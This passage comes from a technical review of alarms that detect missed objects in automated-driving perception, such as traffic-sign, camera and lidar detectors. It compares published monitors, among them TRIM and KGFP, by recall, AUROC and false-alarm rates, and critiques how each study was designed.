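A simpler remedy would be to lower the detector's score threshold so that it keeps more low-scoring boxes. Rahman and colleagues measured the share of missed signs at a range of thresholds. They would have had to keep every box the detector proposed to bring the miss rate in rain or fog down to 25%, the rate on the unaltered images. The threshold that suited the Belgian images also did not suit the German ones. A single threshold therefore cannot hold the miss rate steady, and a car would have to adjust it to the weather and the country.

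A false box is also more harmful than a false alarm, because the planner may treat the box as a sign that the car must obey, whereas an alarm can simply prompt a second look at the region.

The argument has a gap, because Rahman and colleagues report how the misses fall as the threshold drops, but not how many false boxes the detector adds. On the unaltered Belgian images, the alarm leaves about 110 signs undetected and unflagged, and raises about 50 false alarms. A comparison would need the number of false boxes the detector produces at a threshold that also leaves 110 signs undetected, if such a threshold exists. That number may be high, since about half of the warnings from the baseline that learned from discarded boxes were false, even with a second neural network to sort the boxes.

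Vehicles and pedestrians provide better evidence. Taylor and colleagues' night thresholds for them let through far too many false boxes. They also tried choosing a threshold for each image from its pixels, the spread of its confidence scores or the detector's image features, but every version failed tests with criteria set in advance. Even when they chose the best threshold for each image with hindsight, 87% to 91% of the advantage on BDD100K was due to chance. They concluded that the signal a model can learn is in the individual boxes, which favours the sign alarm's approach of judging one region at a time.

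The same work gives less support to the idea that activations help much. Taylor and colleagues first estimated whether a box was real from its score, class, size, position and overlap with other boxes. Adding the detector's class probabilities, its uncertainty about the box edges and a compressed version of its activations reduced the combined penalty for misses and false boxes by 2.8% on BDD100K and 0.5% on DAWN. They used a newer detector and considered only places where it had a candidate box, so these results don't contradict the sign results, but the benefit is far smaller than the 2019 baselines suggest.

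### Which misses the recall counts

Rahman and colleagues define the alarm's recall as

recall = missed-sign regions flagged / (missed-sign regions flagged + missed-sign regions taken for imposters)

Both terms count only excited regions, so a missed sign without one doesn't lower the alarm's recall. If a share e of missed signs leaves a region that overlaps the sign well enough, an alarm with 80% recall by this formula flags 0.8 × e of all missed signs. If e is 80%, the alarm flags 64%, or about 350 of the 540 signs missed in the unaltered images. If e is 50%, it flags 40%, or about 220. Rahman and colleagues write that a missed sign leaves an excited region "most of the time", but give no figure for e.

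The closest measurement is by Miller and colleagues, who found that Faster R-CNN had placed a candidate box on 80% of the objects it missed on COCO. In a collection of low-light photographs, the share was 93%. When the detector had scored a missed object as background, the network that picks its 1,000 candidates had reliably rated the object's location as promising, and they suggest using such ratings as an input to alarms. However, requiring only that one of 1,000 candidates cover the object is a lenient standard, and these shares may not carry over to SSD's excited regions.

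Distant signs are the most likely to leave no usable region. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) note that a sign 200 metres away may cover only 10 by 10 pixels, and that a network often loses the sign's visual features as it shrinks the image. On the grid of 20-pixel cells described earlier, even a single-cell region would have an IoU of at most 0.25 with such a sign. No region could then count as the missed sign, and the test would record a false alarm if the alarm flagged the right cell. The study's rules can therefore make the alarm look better or worse than it is.

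The baselines have a similar blind spot because they inspect only the boxes the detector discarded. In fog, the detector missed 60% of signs at its normal threshold, and the threshold experiment found that about 25% of signs remained undetected even with every proposed box kept. The baselines could therefore find at most 35 of every 60 missed signs, or 58%. Yet the results put both at 80% recall in fog, so their recall must leave out the misses that had no box.

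So 80% recall probably refers to different sets of misses for the alarm and the baselines, and each method had to reject different imposters. The number of imposters strongly affects precision. If the detector discarded many more background boxes than its maps had excited regions, the baselines' task was harder for that reason alone. Rahman and colleagues don't report either number, so the gap between 90% and 49% precision may overstate how much better activations are than pixels.

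### From single images to a moving car

The Belgian test set averages more than one sign per image, while many frames on a real drive contain none. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested a sign-reading system on four driving videos. Signs appeared in 71% of frames in a dense city but only 13% on dark rural roads. Suppose the detector missed the same 540 signs on a road where 13% of frames contained a sign, and false alarms were as common in empty frames as in the Belgian images. The sign alarm would then raise about 370 false alarms along with its 430 correct ones, and its precision would fall from 90% to 54%.

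Detection was also difficult on the dark rural roads, with an mAP50 of 57%. The classifier that reads the signs still had a precision of 68% on those the detector found there, and *Beyond Benchmarks* attributes most of the trouble at night to the detector. Rahman and colleagues simulated rain and fog but not darkness, so their results don't show how well the alarm would work on such roads.

Later sign studies have addressed some of the experiment's other weaknesses, but none tested an alarm for missed signs. The experiment's alarm, for example, was trained only on images without weather effects. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) propose training a monitor on degraded images. They blur each image and blend every pixel with a haze colour, replacing its value x with (1 − ε)x + εC, where C is the colour and ε the strength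 of the haze. They then measure a sign classifier's accuracy at each combination of blur and haze. The monitor learns to recognise from the image whether accuracy is likely to be above 70%, between 40% and 70%, or lower. In their example, the car would drive normally in the first case, limit its speed in the second, and stop or hand over control in the third.

This could help an alarm work in fog, but the haze is artificial. The formula fades near and far objects equally, whereas real fog hides distant signs more. The monitor also needs images already cropped to a sign, so it has no input when the detector misses one.

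Lazar and colleagues, who work at the chip maker Qualcomm, measured misses in real weather. Their system combines a camera with a lidar and follows each sign from frame to frame. It missed 0.49% of signs over 221,068 driving sequences totaling more than 2,500 hours. The miss rate was 0.52% in clear weather, 0.72% in fog, 0.44% in heavy rain and 0.27% in heavy snow. It did not come close to doubling in any of these conditions, as it had in the simulated rain of 2019. But the systems are too different for this to show that the simulation exaggerated the effect of rain, and Lazar and colleagues think that slower driving in bad weather helped by giving their system more views of each sign. Among road types, highways had the highest miss rate, 1.16%.

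Those results come from a private dataset. People checked and corrected its labels, but Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that distant signs are hard to verify in the dark, so the true miss rate at night may exceed the reported 0.17%.

Another weakness of the 2019 design is that the alarm and the detector learned from the same images. A detector usually misses fewer objects in images it has trained on, and those it does miss may be unusual, such as heavily obscured signs. Even if the detector had missed 25% of the 3,663 training signs, the alarm would have had only about 900 missed signs to learn from, despite having 4,640 inputs. Its results on new images show that it still learned something useful, but separate training data might have improved it.

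Groß, Kläs and colleagues used such separate data for a monitor that estimates how likely a sign classifier is to be wrong (*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, 2023). They divided 1,307 image series, each recorded as a car approached a German sign, into sets for training, calibration and testing. They derived the monitor's rules from the training set but estimated its error probabilities from the calibration set, which the classifier was not trained on.

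The largest difference between the 2019 test and driving is that a car's camera records the same sign many times. At 30 metres per second, a car covers the last 100 metres before a sign in 3.3 seconds, and a camera taking ten frames a second records 33 images of it. A miss in one distant frame does no harm if the detector finds the sign in the next. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) accounts for this when it defines failure for a detector of runway signs on a taxiing aircraft. Additional software collects the detector's hits and misses over several images and confirms a sign when there are enough hits. Only a failure to confirm the sign counts as a malfunction, and the safety target is at most two malfunctions in 10,000 taxi operations.

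If misses were independent from frame to frame, a detector that misses 25% of signs per frame would miss the same sign in ten consecutive frames about once in a million cases. At the 60% miss rate in simulated fog, it would do so in only 0.6% of cases.

Groß and colleagues' results suggest this is far too optimistic. Their classifier misread 7.89% of single images. A majority vote over the images seen so far reduced the error to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image. If errors were independent and occurred at the original rate, a vote over ten images would be wrong in fewer than one case in 1,000. Haze or a dirty lens affects images throughout the approach to a sign, so the same error tends to recur. The experiment measured errors in reading signs that had already been located, using images with simulated defects, but persistent conditions would probably make missed detections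 recur too.

Repeated views of a sign also helped little on a set of difficult scenes that Lazar and colleagues used to develop their tracking, which links detections of one sign across frames. Two standard tracking methods lowered the detector's recall from 73% on single frames to 68% and 69%, and Lazar and colleagues' method raised it to 74%. The much lower miss rate of 0.49% comes from different scenes, so tracking alone does not explain it.

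An alarm is most valuable for signs the detector misses the whole time the vehicle approaches them. The 2019 experiment scored each image separately, so it does not show whether the alarm catches those signs or mainly ones the detector would have found a moment later. Rahman and colleagues later moved from finding individual missed signs to predicting the mAP of whole frames.

Signs allow one check that pedestrians don't, because signs stay in place. In *Certified control for train sign classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2025) describe a locomotive whose steering system has a map of the rail yard that shows where signs must stand. If the detector reports nothing at one of these places, the locomotive can brake or act as if there were a stop sign. They did not test this check. The monitor they tested inspects only reported signs and removes false ones. It also rejects some correct detections,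 which lowered the recall of the smallest of their three detectors from 71% to 66%.

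## Experiments with alarms for missed road users that read the detector's own signals

Most alarms for missed cars, cyclists and pedestrians follow the same plan as the traffic-sign alarm. Researchers run a trained detector on labelled data, mark where it makes mistakes, and train a second model to predict those marks from signals that will still be available on the road. *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) divides this work into four stages.

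1. Train the detector on 60% of a labelled driving dataset, then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on the other 40%. For each frame, store signals such as the activations, and compare the detector's boxes with the labels to mark the frame "error" or "no error".
3. Train the monitor on half of the marked frames to predict the mark from the stored signals.
4. Test the monitor on the other half.

Unlike the sign alarm, the monitor therefore learns from frames that the detector was not trained on. The experiments below use different signals and different rules for marking an error, and both choices greatly affect the results.

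### Predicting individual missed cars from the image alone

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, built a monitor that receives only the camera image when it runs, and none of the detector's signals. They treated the detector as a black box because its internal outputs may be unavailable and because a missed object may not produce strong activations.

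They also doubted that people can list the features of a missed object in advance. They checked four common explanations for misses on KITTI: the object is cut off by the edge of the image, largely hidden, at least 50 metres away, or at most 25 pixels high. For each of two detectors, more than 28% of the misses fitted none of these.

To collect misses, Yang and colleagues took an SSD detector trained on the everyday photographs of Pascal VOC and ran it on KITTI's street images. They kept the 5,184 images in which it missed at least one car, with 13,265 missed cars in total, and randomly set aside 15% of the images for testing. The monitor is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image. One output scores each position as the possible centre of a missed car, another gives the height and width of the box there, and a third marks the part of the image that contains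 the misses. Missed cars cover only about 2% of the pixels, so a network could do well in training by predicting nothing anywhere. Yang and colleagues prevent this by limiting the training penalty to the marked part.

On the test images, the monitor found 1,703 of 1,933 missed cars and produced 375 false boxes, for a recall of 88.10% and a precision of 81.95%. Lowering the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.3 raised recall only to 89.74% and precision only to 83.71%, so badly placed boxes caused few of the errors.

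Yang and colleagues then added the predicted boxes to the detector's list and removed duplicates, so the monitor corrected the list instead of only raising an alarm. The detector's recall for cars rose from 35% to 89%, and its precision from 89% to 92%. The size of these gains is uncertain, because their counts of found and missed cars add up to 3,058 before the boxes were added and 4,009 afterward, when the two totals should match.

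The starting recall of 35% matters more. The detector missed nearly two of every three cars, probably because it was trained on a different kind of picture. A monitor trained on KITTI can therefore do well just by finding cars, and Yang and colleagues did not compare it with an ordinary detector trained on the same images. Every test image also contained a missed car, so the test does not measure how often the monitor raises a false alarm when the detector has found everything.

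The benefit was much smaller on unfamiliar images. On KITTI, adding the predictions raised the detector's F1 score by 40 percentage points. It rose by 8.2 points on nuScenes, a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, and by 4.8 points on scenes from a video game.

### From missed objects to unreliable frames

Yatbaz and colleagues trained monitors to judge whole frames instead of locating each miss. They began with camera detectors and used activations from the last layer of the backbone, the part of a detector that turns the image into feature maps. In *Introspection of 2D Object Detection Using Processed Neural Activation Patterns* (2023), they argued that raw activations can mislead a monitor, and reported that when the activations were processed first, the monitor missed 14% fewer errors on BDD100K.

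Their 2024 comparison was a stricter test of the idea, with five kinds of input and two detectors, Faster R-CNN and the simpler FCOS. They marked a frame as an error if its mAP was below 0.5. The table gives each monitor's AUROC.

| Input to the monitor | BDD100K, FCOS | BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | KITTI, FCOS | KITTI, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel | 0.837 | 0.825 | 0.832 | 0.840 |
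| Full feature maps, weakest activations set to zero | 0.810 | 0.768 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Full feature maps | 0.779 | 0.762 | 0.807 | 0.815 |
| Maps from several layers, averaged over channels | 0.692 | 0.697 | 0.762 | 0.741 |
| Image properties and the detector's output | 0.663 | 0.666 | 0.605 | 0.572 |

The simple statistics in the top row, which Rahman and colleagues had introduced in *Per-frame mAP Prediction*, did best in three of the four settings. On BDD100K with FCOS, however, removing the weakest activations left 11% of error frames unflagged, against 20% for the statistics. Each of these figures comes from a single threshold, and Yatbaz and colleagues do not give the corresponding false-alarm rates, so a low figure may only reflect frequent alarms. For example, one variant left only 1% of KITTI's error frames unflagged, but its AUROC was 0.46, so it must have raised an alarm on nearly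 every frame.

In later work they marked a frame as an error when the detector missed at least one object. They stopped using mAP to mark frames because it can stay above 0.5 when the detector misses one vehicle among many.

*LFA* applies the same rule to camera detectors. Its monitor receives the average of each channel from all four stages of the backbone and learns how much weight to give each stage. The AUROC was 0.91 on KITTI and 0.80 on BDD100K for the detector DETR, and 0.84 and 0.72 for Faster R-CNN. These values are 0.02 to 0.05 higher than with a monitor that uses only the last stage. *LFA* isolates the effect of the learned weights only on KITTI with Faster R-CNN. There, the AUROC was 0.79 with the last stage alone, 0.82 with an unweighted average of all stages, and 0.84 with the learned weights, so the weights account for less than half of the gain.

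### Why early layers help with laser scans

A laser scanner returns a cloud of points instead of a dense image. PointPillars, a widely used detector for such data, sorts the points into vertical columns, computes features for each column, and arranges these features in a grid viewed from above. A convolutional backbone then processes the grid much like an image. CenterPoint, a newer detector, also uses a grid viewed from above, but it first locates the centres of objects and then works out their boxes.

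In *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) found that far less than 1% of the activations in the grid were above zero, which left hardly any weak ones to remove. They therefore tested a different idea, that the last layer comes too late in the network to show what the detector missed.

The backbone repeatedly merges neighbouring cells into coarser ones. Suppose a distant pedestrian returns five laser points, which fill two cells of the original grid. After the backbone halves the resolution twice, each cell covers sixteen of the original ones, and the pedestrian's points share a cell with the road and perhaps a parked car. If the detector has not learned to recognise such a faint pattern as a person, later layers may contain no sign of the pedestrian, but the original grid still contains the two occupied cells.

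The results fit this explanation. Here a frame counted as an error if any labelled object lacked a box with an IoU above 0.7. The times cover only the monitor, running on an ordinary processor.

| Input to the monitor | AUROC, KITTI with PointPillars | AUROC, nuScenes with CenterPoint | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid before the backbone | 0.842 | 0.920 | 54 ms |
| Middle layer | 0.837 | 0.933 | 9 ms |
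| Last layer | 0.804 | 0.892 | 5 ms |
| All of these, reduced to one resolution | 0.831 | 0.929 | 5 ms |
| Mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel | 0.600 | 0.732 | not given |

The finer grid takes the monitor longer to process because it has many more cells. Combining the layers at a coarser resolution keeps most of the accuracy and takes about as long as using the last layer alone.

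The channel statistics, which worked so well with cameras, performed worst here. On KITTI, the monitor that used them raised an alarm on 85% of the error-free frames. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that the statistics oversimplify sparse activations. In a mostly empty grid, a channel's average barely changes when one pedestrian appears or disappears.

The preference for early layers does not seem to extend to cameras. In *LFA*, the monitor for Faster R-CNN gave the earliest stage almost no weight. It relied most on the second stage for KITTI and the third for BDD100K. However, LFA may underrate early layers because it averages each channel over the whole image before the monitor receives it, which would erase the fine detail that makes those layers useful.

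### Which misses should count

An alarm for any missed object is of little use if the detector nearly always misses something. When Yatbaz and colleagues counted objects in every direction and at every distance, 98% of the nuScenes frames contained a miss, so an alarm that was always on would have been right 98% of the time. The AUROC of 0.933 above therefore measures how well the monitor separated frames with a miss from the remaining 2%, which may have shown unusually empty streets and been easy to recognise.

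In *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) counted only objects inside an ellipse around the car, which reaches 30 metres ahead, 20 metres behind and 10 metres to each side. With the same detector, this reduced the share of frames with a miss from 98% to 75% on nuScenes and from 63% to 33% on KITTI.

Yatbaz and colleagues compared two ways of training a monitor for the area inside the ellipse. One removes the laser points outside the ellipse and passes the rest through a copy of the detector's early stages and backbone, so that the activations contain only nearby objects. The other leaves the scan whole and changes only the marks in the training data. Removing the points raised the AUROC from 0.770 to 0.809 on nuScenes but lowered it from 0.835 to 0.738 on KITTI. They suggest that the results may differ because KITTI's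 labels cover only the area in front of the car, so fewer irrelevant objects interfere with a monitor that uses the whole scan. Removing points also cuts through objects at the border of the ellipse and requires extra computation, so it is hard to justify without testing it on the data in question.

*Multi-layer self-assessment with filtering for 3D object detection in autonomous vehicles*, a December 2025 paper by the same group, added filtering by object. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) describe filtering by region and by object as ways to focus a monitor on safety-critical areas and missed objects. Their own marks restrict both the area and the type of object.

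### TRIM: a monitor with a short memory

The earlier monitors for laser scans judge each frame separately. When a van gradually hides a cyclist, the number of laser points on the cyclist may shrink over a second or two before the detector loses the cyclist. TRIM gives the monitor a few recent frames so that it can use such changes.

1. An unmodified CenterPoint detector processes each scan. TRIM copies its activations from the first block of the backbone (128 channels), the second block (256 channels) and the neck (256 channels), which enlarges the feature maps again after the backbone has shrunk them.
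2. For every channel, it computes five statistics over the whole grid: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The 640 channels yield 3,200 numbers per frame.
3. It rescales the numbers from each part of the detector so that no part dominates.
4. A small network compresses each frame to 128 numbers and then applies learned filters along the sequence of frames.
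5. The network outputs the probability that the current frame contains a miss.

The filters are causal, meaning they cover only the current frame and earlier ones, since a moving car would not yet have later frames. Each filter spans five frames. TRIM applies two in succession, so its output can depend on up to nine frames, the current one and the eight before it. The main version uses four.

Each frame is marked according to the road users in a corridor that extends 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to each side. Eight kinds of road user count, from pedestrians and bicycles to buses and trailers. A frame is an error if the detector misses at least one of them, meaning that it puts no box of the right class with its centre within 3 metres of the road user, measured on the ground. For a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, a pedestrian box 2 metres too far to the left would still count as a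 detection. A missed pedestrian 8 metres to the side doesn't affect the mark, because they are outside the corridor.

Yatbaz and colleagues trained the monitor on 560 nuScenes scenes, tuned it on another 140 and tested it on 150. Each scene lasts 20 seconds and has labels for two frames per second. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 (15.25%) contained a miss. The 700 training and tuning scenes appear to be the standard nuScenes training set, which developers normally use to train CenterPoint, so the monitor may have been trained and tuned on the same scenes as the detector. This overlap probably had little effect, because 14% of the frames in those 700 scenes contained a miss, almost the same share as in the test.

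The table shows the test results, averaged over three training runs for the learned monitors.

| Monitor | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Detector confidence, one frame | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Detector confidence, average of four frames | 0.423 | 95.9% |
| Distance from error-free training frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| Both blocks and neck, one frame | 0.679 | 82.6% |
| Both blocks and neck, four frames | 0.692 | 82.7% |
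| Both blocks, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| Both blocks, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

Apart from the extra frames, the monitors in the last two rows have the same inputs, marks and training settings. Adding the frames raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704 and lowered the false-alarm rate at 95% recall from 81.8% to 75.9%. Most of the gain in AUROC seems to come from very recent history, since with the neck included, two frames gave 0.694 and eight gave 0.697. The false-alarm rate benefited more from longer sequences, falling to 77.4% with eight frames, although four frames had brought no improvement.

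It is uncertain how much of the gain would carry over to other drives. The AUROC of the best monitor varied by only 0.003 between training runs, but all the runs used the same test scenes. On the 140 scenes for tuning, the same monitor scored 0.736. Yatbaz and colleagues attribute the 0.032 difference from its test score to chance differences between scenes, and this difference is larger than the 0.018 gain from the extra frames. Comparing both monitors on the same scenes removes part of this variation, but a test on a different dataset would be more convincing. The researchers also found the best combination of layers by comparing all seven on the test scenes, which could slightly inflate its score.

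TRIM reached an AUROC of 0.694 with the second block alone, 0.661 with the first block and 0.637 with the neck. Adding the neck to the two blocks lowered the result from 0.704 to 0.692. These results partly reverse the finding from the earlier experiment with CenterPoint, where the first block beat the last layer of the backbone. The earlier monitor received full feature maps, while TRIM receives statistics over the whole grid. The fine resolution of the first block is probably of little use once TRIM has averaged away the positions.

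TRIM takes little computing time. The best version of the final network takes 0.159 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor, and computing the statistics takes less than a millisecond on a graphics card. Using four frames instead of one adds 0.052 milliseconds.

The false alarms are a much bigger obstacle. The best monitor had a false-alarm rate of 24% at 50% recall, 50% at 80% recall and 64% at 90% recall. At 99% recall, every version raised a false alarm on more than 90% of the error-free frames. At 80% recall, the best monitor would raise about 730 correct alarms and 2,560 false ones on the test set, a precision of 22%. Flagging frames at random would give a precision of 15%.

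### Why confidence was worse than guessing

The confidence baseline in TRIM takes the highest score the detector gives any box in a frame and treats a low value as a sign of a possible miss. Its AUROC of 0.436 means that a frame with a miss usually had a higher maximum score than a frame without one. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and more objects tend to produce a higher maximum score.

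Suppose the detector has a 5% chance of missing each object and a 20% chance of giving it a score above 0.9, independently of the other objects. In a street with two objects, the chance of at least one miss is 10%, and the chance of at least one score above 0.9 is 36%. With twelve objects, these chances rise to 46% and 93%. The crowded street is more likely to contain a miss and more likely to contain a very confident detection, although neither causes the other.

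Like average confidence, the highest score comes from what the detector has found, so it does not account for missed objects. Averaging the scores over four frames cannot fix this, and the AUROC fell slightly to 0.423. The baseline reached 98% recall at its chosen threshold, but only because it also flagged 99% of the error-free frames.

Reversing the rule, so that high confidence triggers the alarm, would give an AUROC of 0.564, but this would mostly be a crude way of recognising busy streets. The learned monitors may also rely partly on how busy the street is, since the number and spread of objects affect the channel statistics. A baseline that counts the detector's boxes would help to settle this, but TRIM does not include one.

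The result rules out the maximum score as an alarm, but other uses of confidence may work better. The maximum leaves out all the low-scoring candidate boxes, and Taylor and colleagues showed that these can hold evidence of missed objects. *LFA* includes a baseline described as trained on confidence scores, with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85. However, the baseline is abbreviated SF, which stands for activation statistics in the papers of Yatbaz and colleagues, so it is unclear which signal it used. In their 2024 camera experiment, a monitor that combined the lowest, highest and mean confidence with box counts and image properties never exceeded an AUROC of 0.67.

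### Warning before the miss

Yatbaz and colleagues also trained TRIM to predict misses in later frames from the current frame and the three before it. This version included the neck.

| Time ahead | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame | 0.692 | 82.7% |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.697 | 79.9% |
| 1.0 seconds | 0.690 | 80.3% |
| 1.5 seconds | 0.687 | 82.2% |
| 2.5 seconds | 0.668 | 87.1% |

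Predicting misses half a second ahead was no harder than detecting current ones. The activations may change before the detector loses an object, which would give a car time to slow down. Another possible explanation is that misses persist. If the detector misses a pedestrian for three seconds, a monitor that flags the miss now will also be right about the frame one second later, even if it cannot predict new misses. Yatbaz and colleagues acknowledge that persistent errors may contribute. Separating the two explanations would require testing the monitor only on frames in which the detector still finds every road user, and measuring whether it predicts the first miss.

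They conclude that TRIM should serve as a "low-cost supervisory signal", not as a standalone safety mechanism. A system could combine TRIM's score with other evidence, for example by giving the score more weight when a second sensor also disagrees with the detector.

### Why the 2021 results look so much better

Yang and colleagues found 88% of the missed cars with a precision of 82%, while about four in five of TRIM's alarms are false at a similar recall. Much of this difference comes from differences between the tests.

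In 2021, the detector missed at least one car in 5,184 of KITTI's 7,481 labelled images. A frame alarm that sounded constantly would have had a precision of 69% on all 7,481 images, and 100% on the images selected for the test, all of which contained a miss. On TRIM's test frames, its precision would be 15%. The large number of misses also raised the monitor's precision for individual cars. If a better detector had missed only a tenth as many cars, the monitor's precision would have been 31%, assuming it still found the same share of the misses and produced the same 375 false boxes.

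The tasks also differ. Yang and colleagues' monitor receives the whole image, can search each part of it for a car, and gets credit for each one it finds. TRIM has to detect a single missing object from statistics that cover the entire scan. If the scan extends 50 metres in every direction, the corridor that determines the mark makes up 5.5% of its area. TRIM cannot tell from a change in a channel's mean whether the change came from the corridor or from behind the car.

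The results also depend on how a miss is defined. In the 2021 work, a car counted as missed if no box overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.5, so a car with a badly placed box could count as missed. TRIM tolerates an error of 3 metres, so its misses are mostly objects with no box nearby. When Yatbaz and colleagues reduced this distance, the AUROC rose, but the false-alarm rate at 95% recall hardly changed.

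Their own experiments with CenterPoint on nuScenes allow a closer comparison because the detector and dataset stay the same. The table shows the best single-frame AUROC for each kind of input.

| Misses that count | Frames with a miss | AUROC, full feature maps | AUROC, channel statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any object in any direction | 98% | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Objects in the ellipse around the car | 75% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
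| Road users in the corridor ahead (TRIM) | 15% | not tested | 0.69 |

The AUROC dropped sharply with full feature maps once distant objects no longer counted, but with channel statistics it was already low under the most generous definition and has changed little since. TRIM's modest results are therefore probably due largely to compressing each channel to five numbers, which Yatbaz and colleagues did to keep sequences of frames manageable. They have not tested whether four frames of statistics are better than one frame of full maps, so the extra frames may not make up for the detail lost in compression.

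## Experiments with alarms that compare the detector with a second source

A monitor that reads a detector's activations can catch a missed object only if the object affected those activations. If the network produces the same activations for a pedestrian in a dark coat as for the wall behind, the monitor cannot detect the pedestrian. A second source, which can be another network, another sensor, other frames of the same video, or a map, may still provide evidence of a missed object. The alarm sounds when the two sources disagree, so it cannot catch objects that both miss.

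### A second network on the same image

Zimmermann and colleagues built the monitor KGFP to warn when the detector YOLOv8 has missed a person. Its second source is DINO, a general-purpose image model trained on unlabelled pictures.

1. It copies three feature maps from YOLOv8, with 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells, which serve to detect small, medium and large objects.
2. DINO summarises the whole image in 768 numbers.
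3. Attention layers, which let a network weigh each part of its input against other parts, merge the three maps and relate them to DINO's summary.
4. One small network compresses the merged maps to 64 numbers, and another compresses DINO's summary to 64 numbers.
5. KGFP treats the two lists, a and b, as arrows in a 64-dimensional space and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

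The angle between the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 16 degrees, and its cosine is 0.96. The arrows (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, so the cosine is 0.

KGFP computes one vector from YOLOv8 and another from DINO, and measures the angle between them. Both models stay fixed while the rest of KGFP is trained on labelled COCO photographs. Training narrows the angle for images in which YOLOv8 detected every person and widens it for images in which it missed someone. The alarm sounds when the angle exceeds about 33 degrees (a cosine below 0.843).

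KGFP should raise an alarm if either network produces random output, because two random vectors in 64 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. But an unfamiliar image may not produce random output. KGFP's AUROC fell from 0.93 on ordinary COCO photographs to an average of 0.80 over six collections of unusual images, so this safeguard worked only partly.

Zimmermann and colleagues used KGFP as a gate that rejects images it classifies as unsafe. They set the threshold so that the gate rejected 5% of the safe images in a validation set, and kept that threshold for all the tests. The table gives YOLOv8's recall for people, first on all images and then on those the gate accepted.

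| Images | All images | Accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Average without COCO | 29.1% | 34.2% |

The paper's conclusion gives person recall as 85% on both familiar and novel images, but its table contradicts this. In the table's weather row, which matters most for driving, YOLOv8 still missed 28.6% of the people in images that KGFP had let through. The 5% false-alarm rate may not hold for these images, because Zimmermann and colleagues set it on COCO images and don't report the rate on the unusual ones.

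Most of the benefit seems to come from using both networks, and little from the angle. A monitor trained on DINO's summary alone reached 69.1% on COCO, while an ordinary classifier that received both sources reached 83.7%, compared with 84.5% for KGFP. Replacing DINO with any of three other image models made little difference. However, the experiments did not include a monitor trained on YOLOv8's activations alone with the same labels. The monitors that used only those activations were novelty detectors, which never learned from examples of misses and reached about 65%. It is therefore unclear how much of KGFP's performance required a second network.

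### What recall on accepted images measures

Recall on accepted images can rise because the gate rejects crowds. Suppose 90 photographs show two people each, and the detector finds 153 of these 180 people. Ten more photographs show crowds of 20, and the detector finds 100 of those 200 people. Recall is 67% over all the images, but 85% if the gate rejects every crowd, which is about as high as KGFP's result. None of these rejections is a false alarm, because the detector missed someone in each crowd. But the gate gives no warning about the 27 people missed in the other photographs.

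KGFP may do better than such a gate, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. The random gate that Zimmermann and colleagues mention as a reference can't be used to test this, because it refuses crowded and empty images equally often. As with TRIM, a simple count of the detector's boxes would be a more useful comparison for both recall and AUROC.

The paper's tables also omit the share of images that the gate refuses, but the recall figures limit how many of the people can be in accepted images. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of all the people in the COCO test. If it found 84.5% of those in accepted images, those images can contain at most 64.3 / 84.5, or 76%, of the people. At least 24% were therefore in refused images, and that minimum assumes YOLOv8 found nobody there. If it found half of the people in refused images, those images held 59% of all the people. Even with a false-alarm rate of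 5%, a car with this gate could spend much of its time on a busy street under an alarm.

Every check also requires running DINO, which has 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with 2.6 million in KGFP's own part. Zimmermann and colleagues call the extra computation significant, but they computed DINO's summaries in advance for their experiments and did not measure the delay. They suggest checking only some video frames. At ten frames a second, checking every fifth frame would leave half a second between checks.

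### A second method on the same laser scan

DINO and YOLOv8 process the same image, so poor lighting affects the input to both. The monitor in *Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) also shares its main sensor with the detector, but it looks for objects very differently. The detector, PointPillars, learns from examples what a car or a cyclist looks like in a laser scan, while the monitor starts from geometry.

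The monitor compares each laser point with its neighbours above and below. On a road the slope between neighbouring points is small, and Buerkle and colleagues allow up to 5 degrees. Points that stand well above the road, but low enough for the car to hit, count as obstacles. Two neural networks check doubtful points, one using the laser scan and the other the camera image. They can add obstacle points but can't remove any that the geometric rule classes as clear obstacles. The monitor then places the remaining obstacle points in a grid viewed from above and compares the occupied cells with the detector's boxes. An occupied cell without a box suggests that the detector missed an object, whatever its type.

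The test used street scenes from the Lyft dataset and counted only the 3,046 objects that were on the road, up to 36 metres ahead and 8.5 metres to the side. The table shows how many of these objects PointPillars missed at different confidence thresholds, with and without the monitor's corrections.

| Threshold | Misses, detector alone | False objects, detector alone | Misses, with monitor | False objects, with monitor |
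|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 224 | 4 | 179 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 115 | 4 | 124 |
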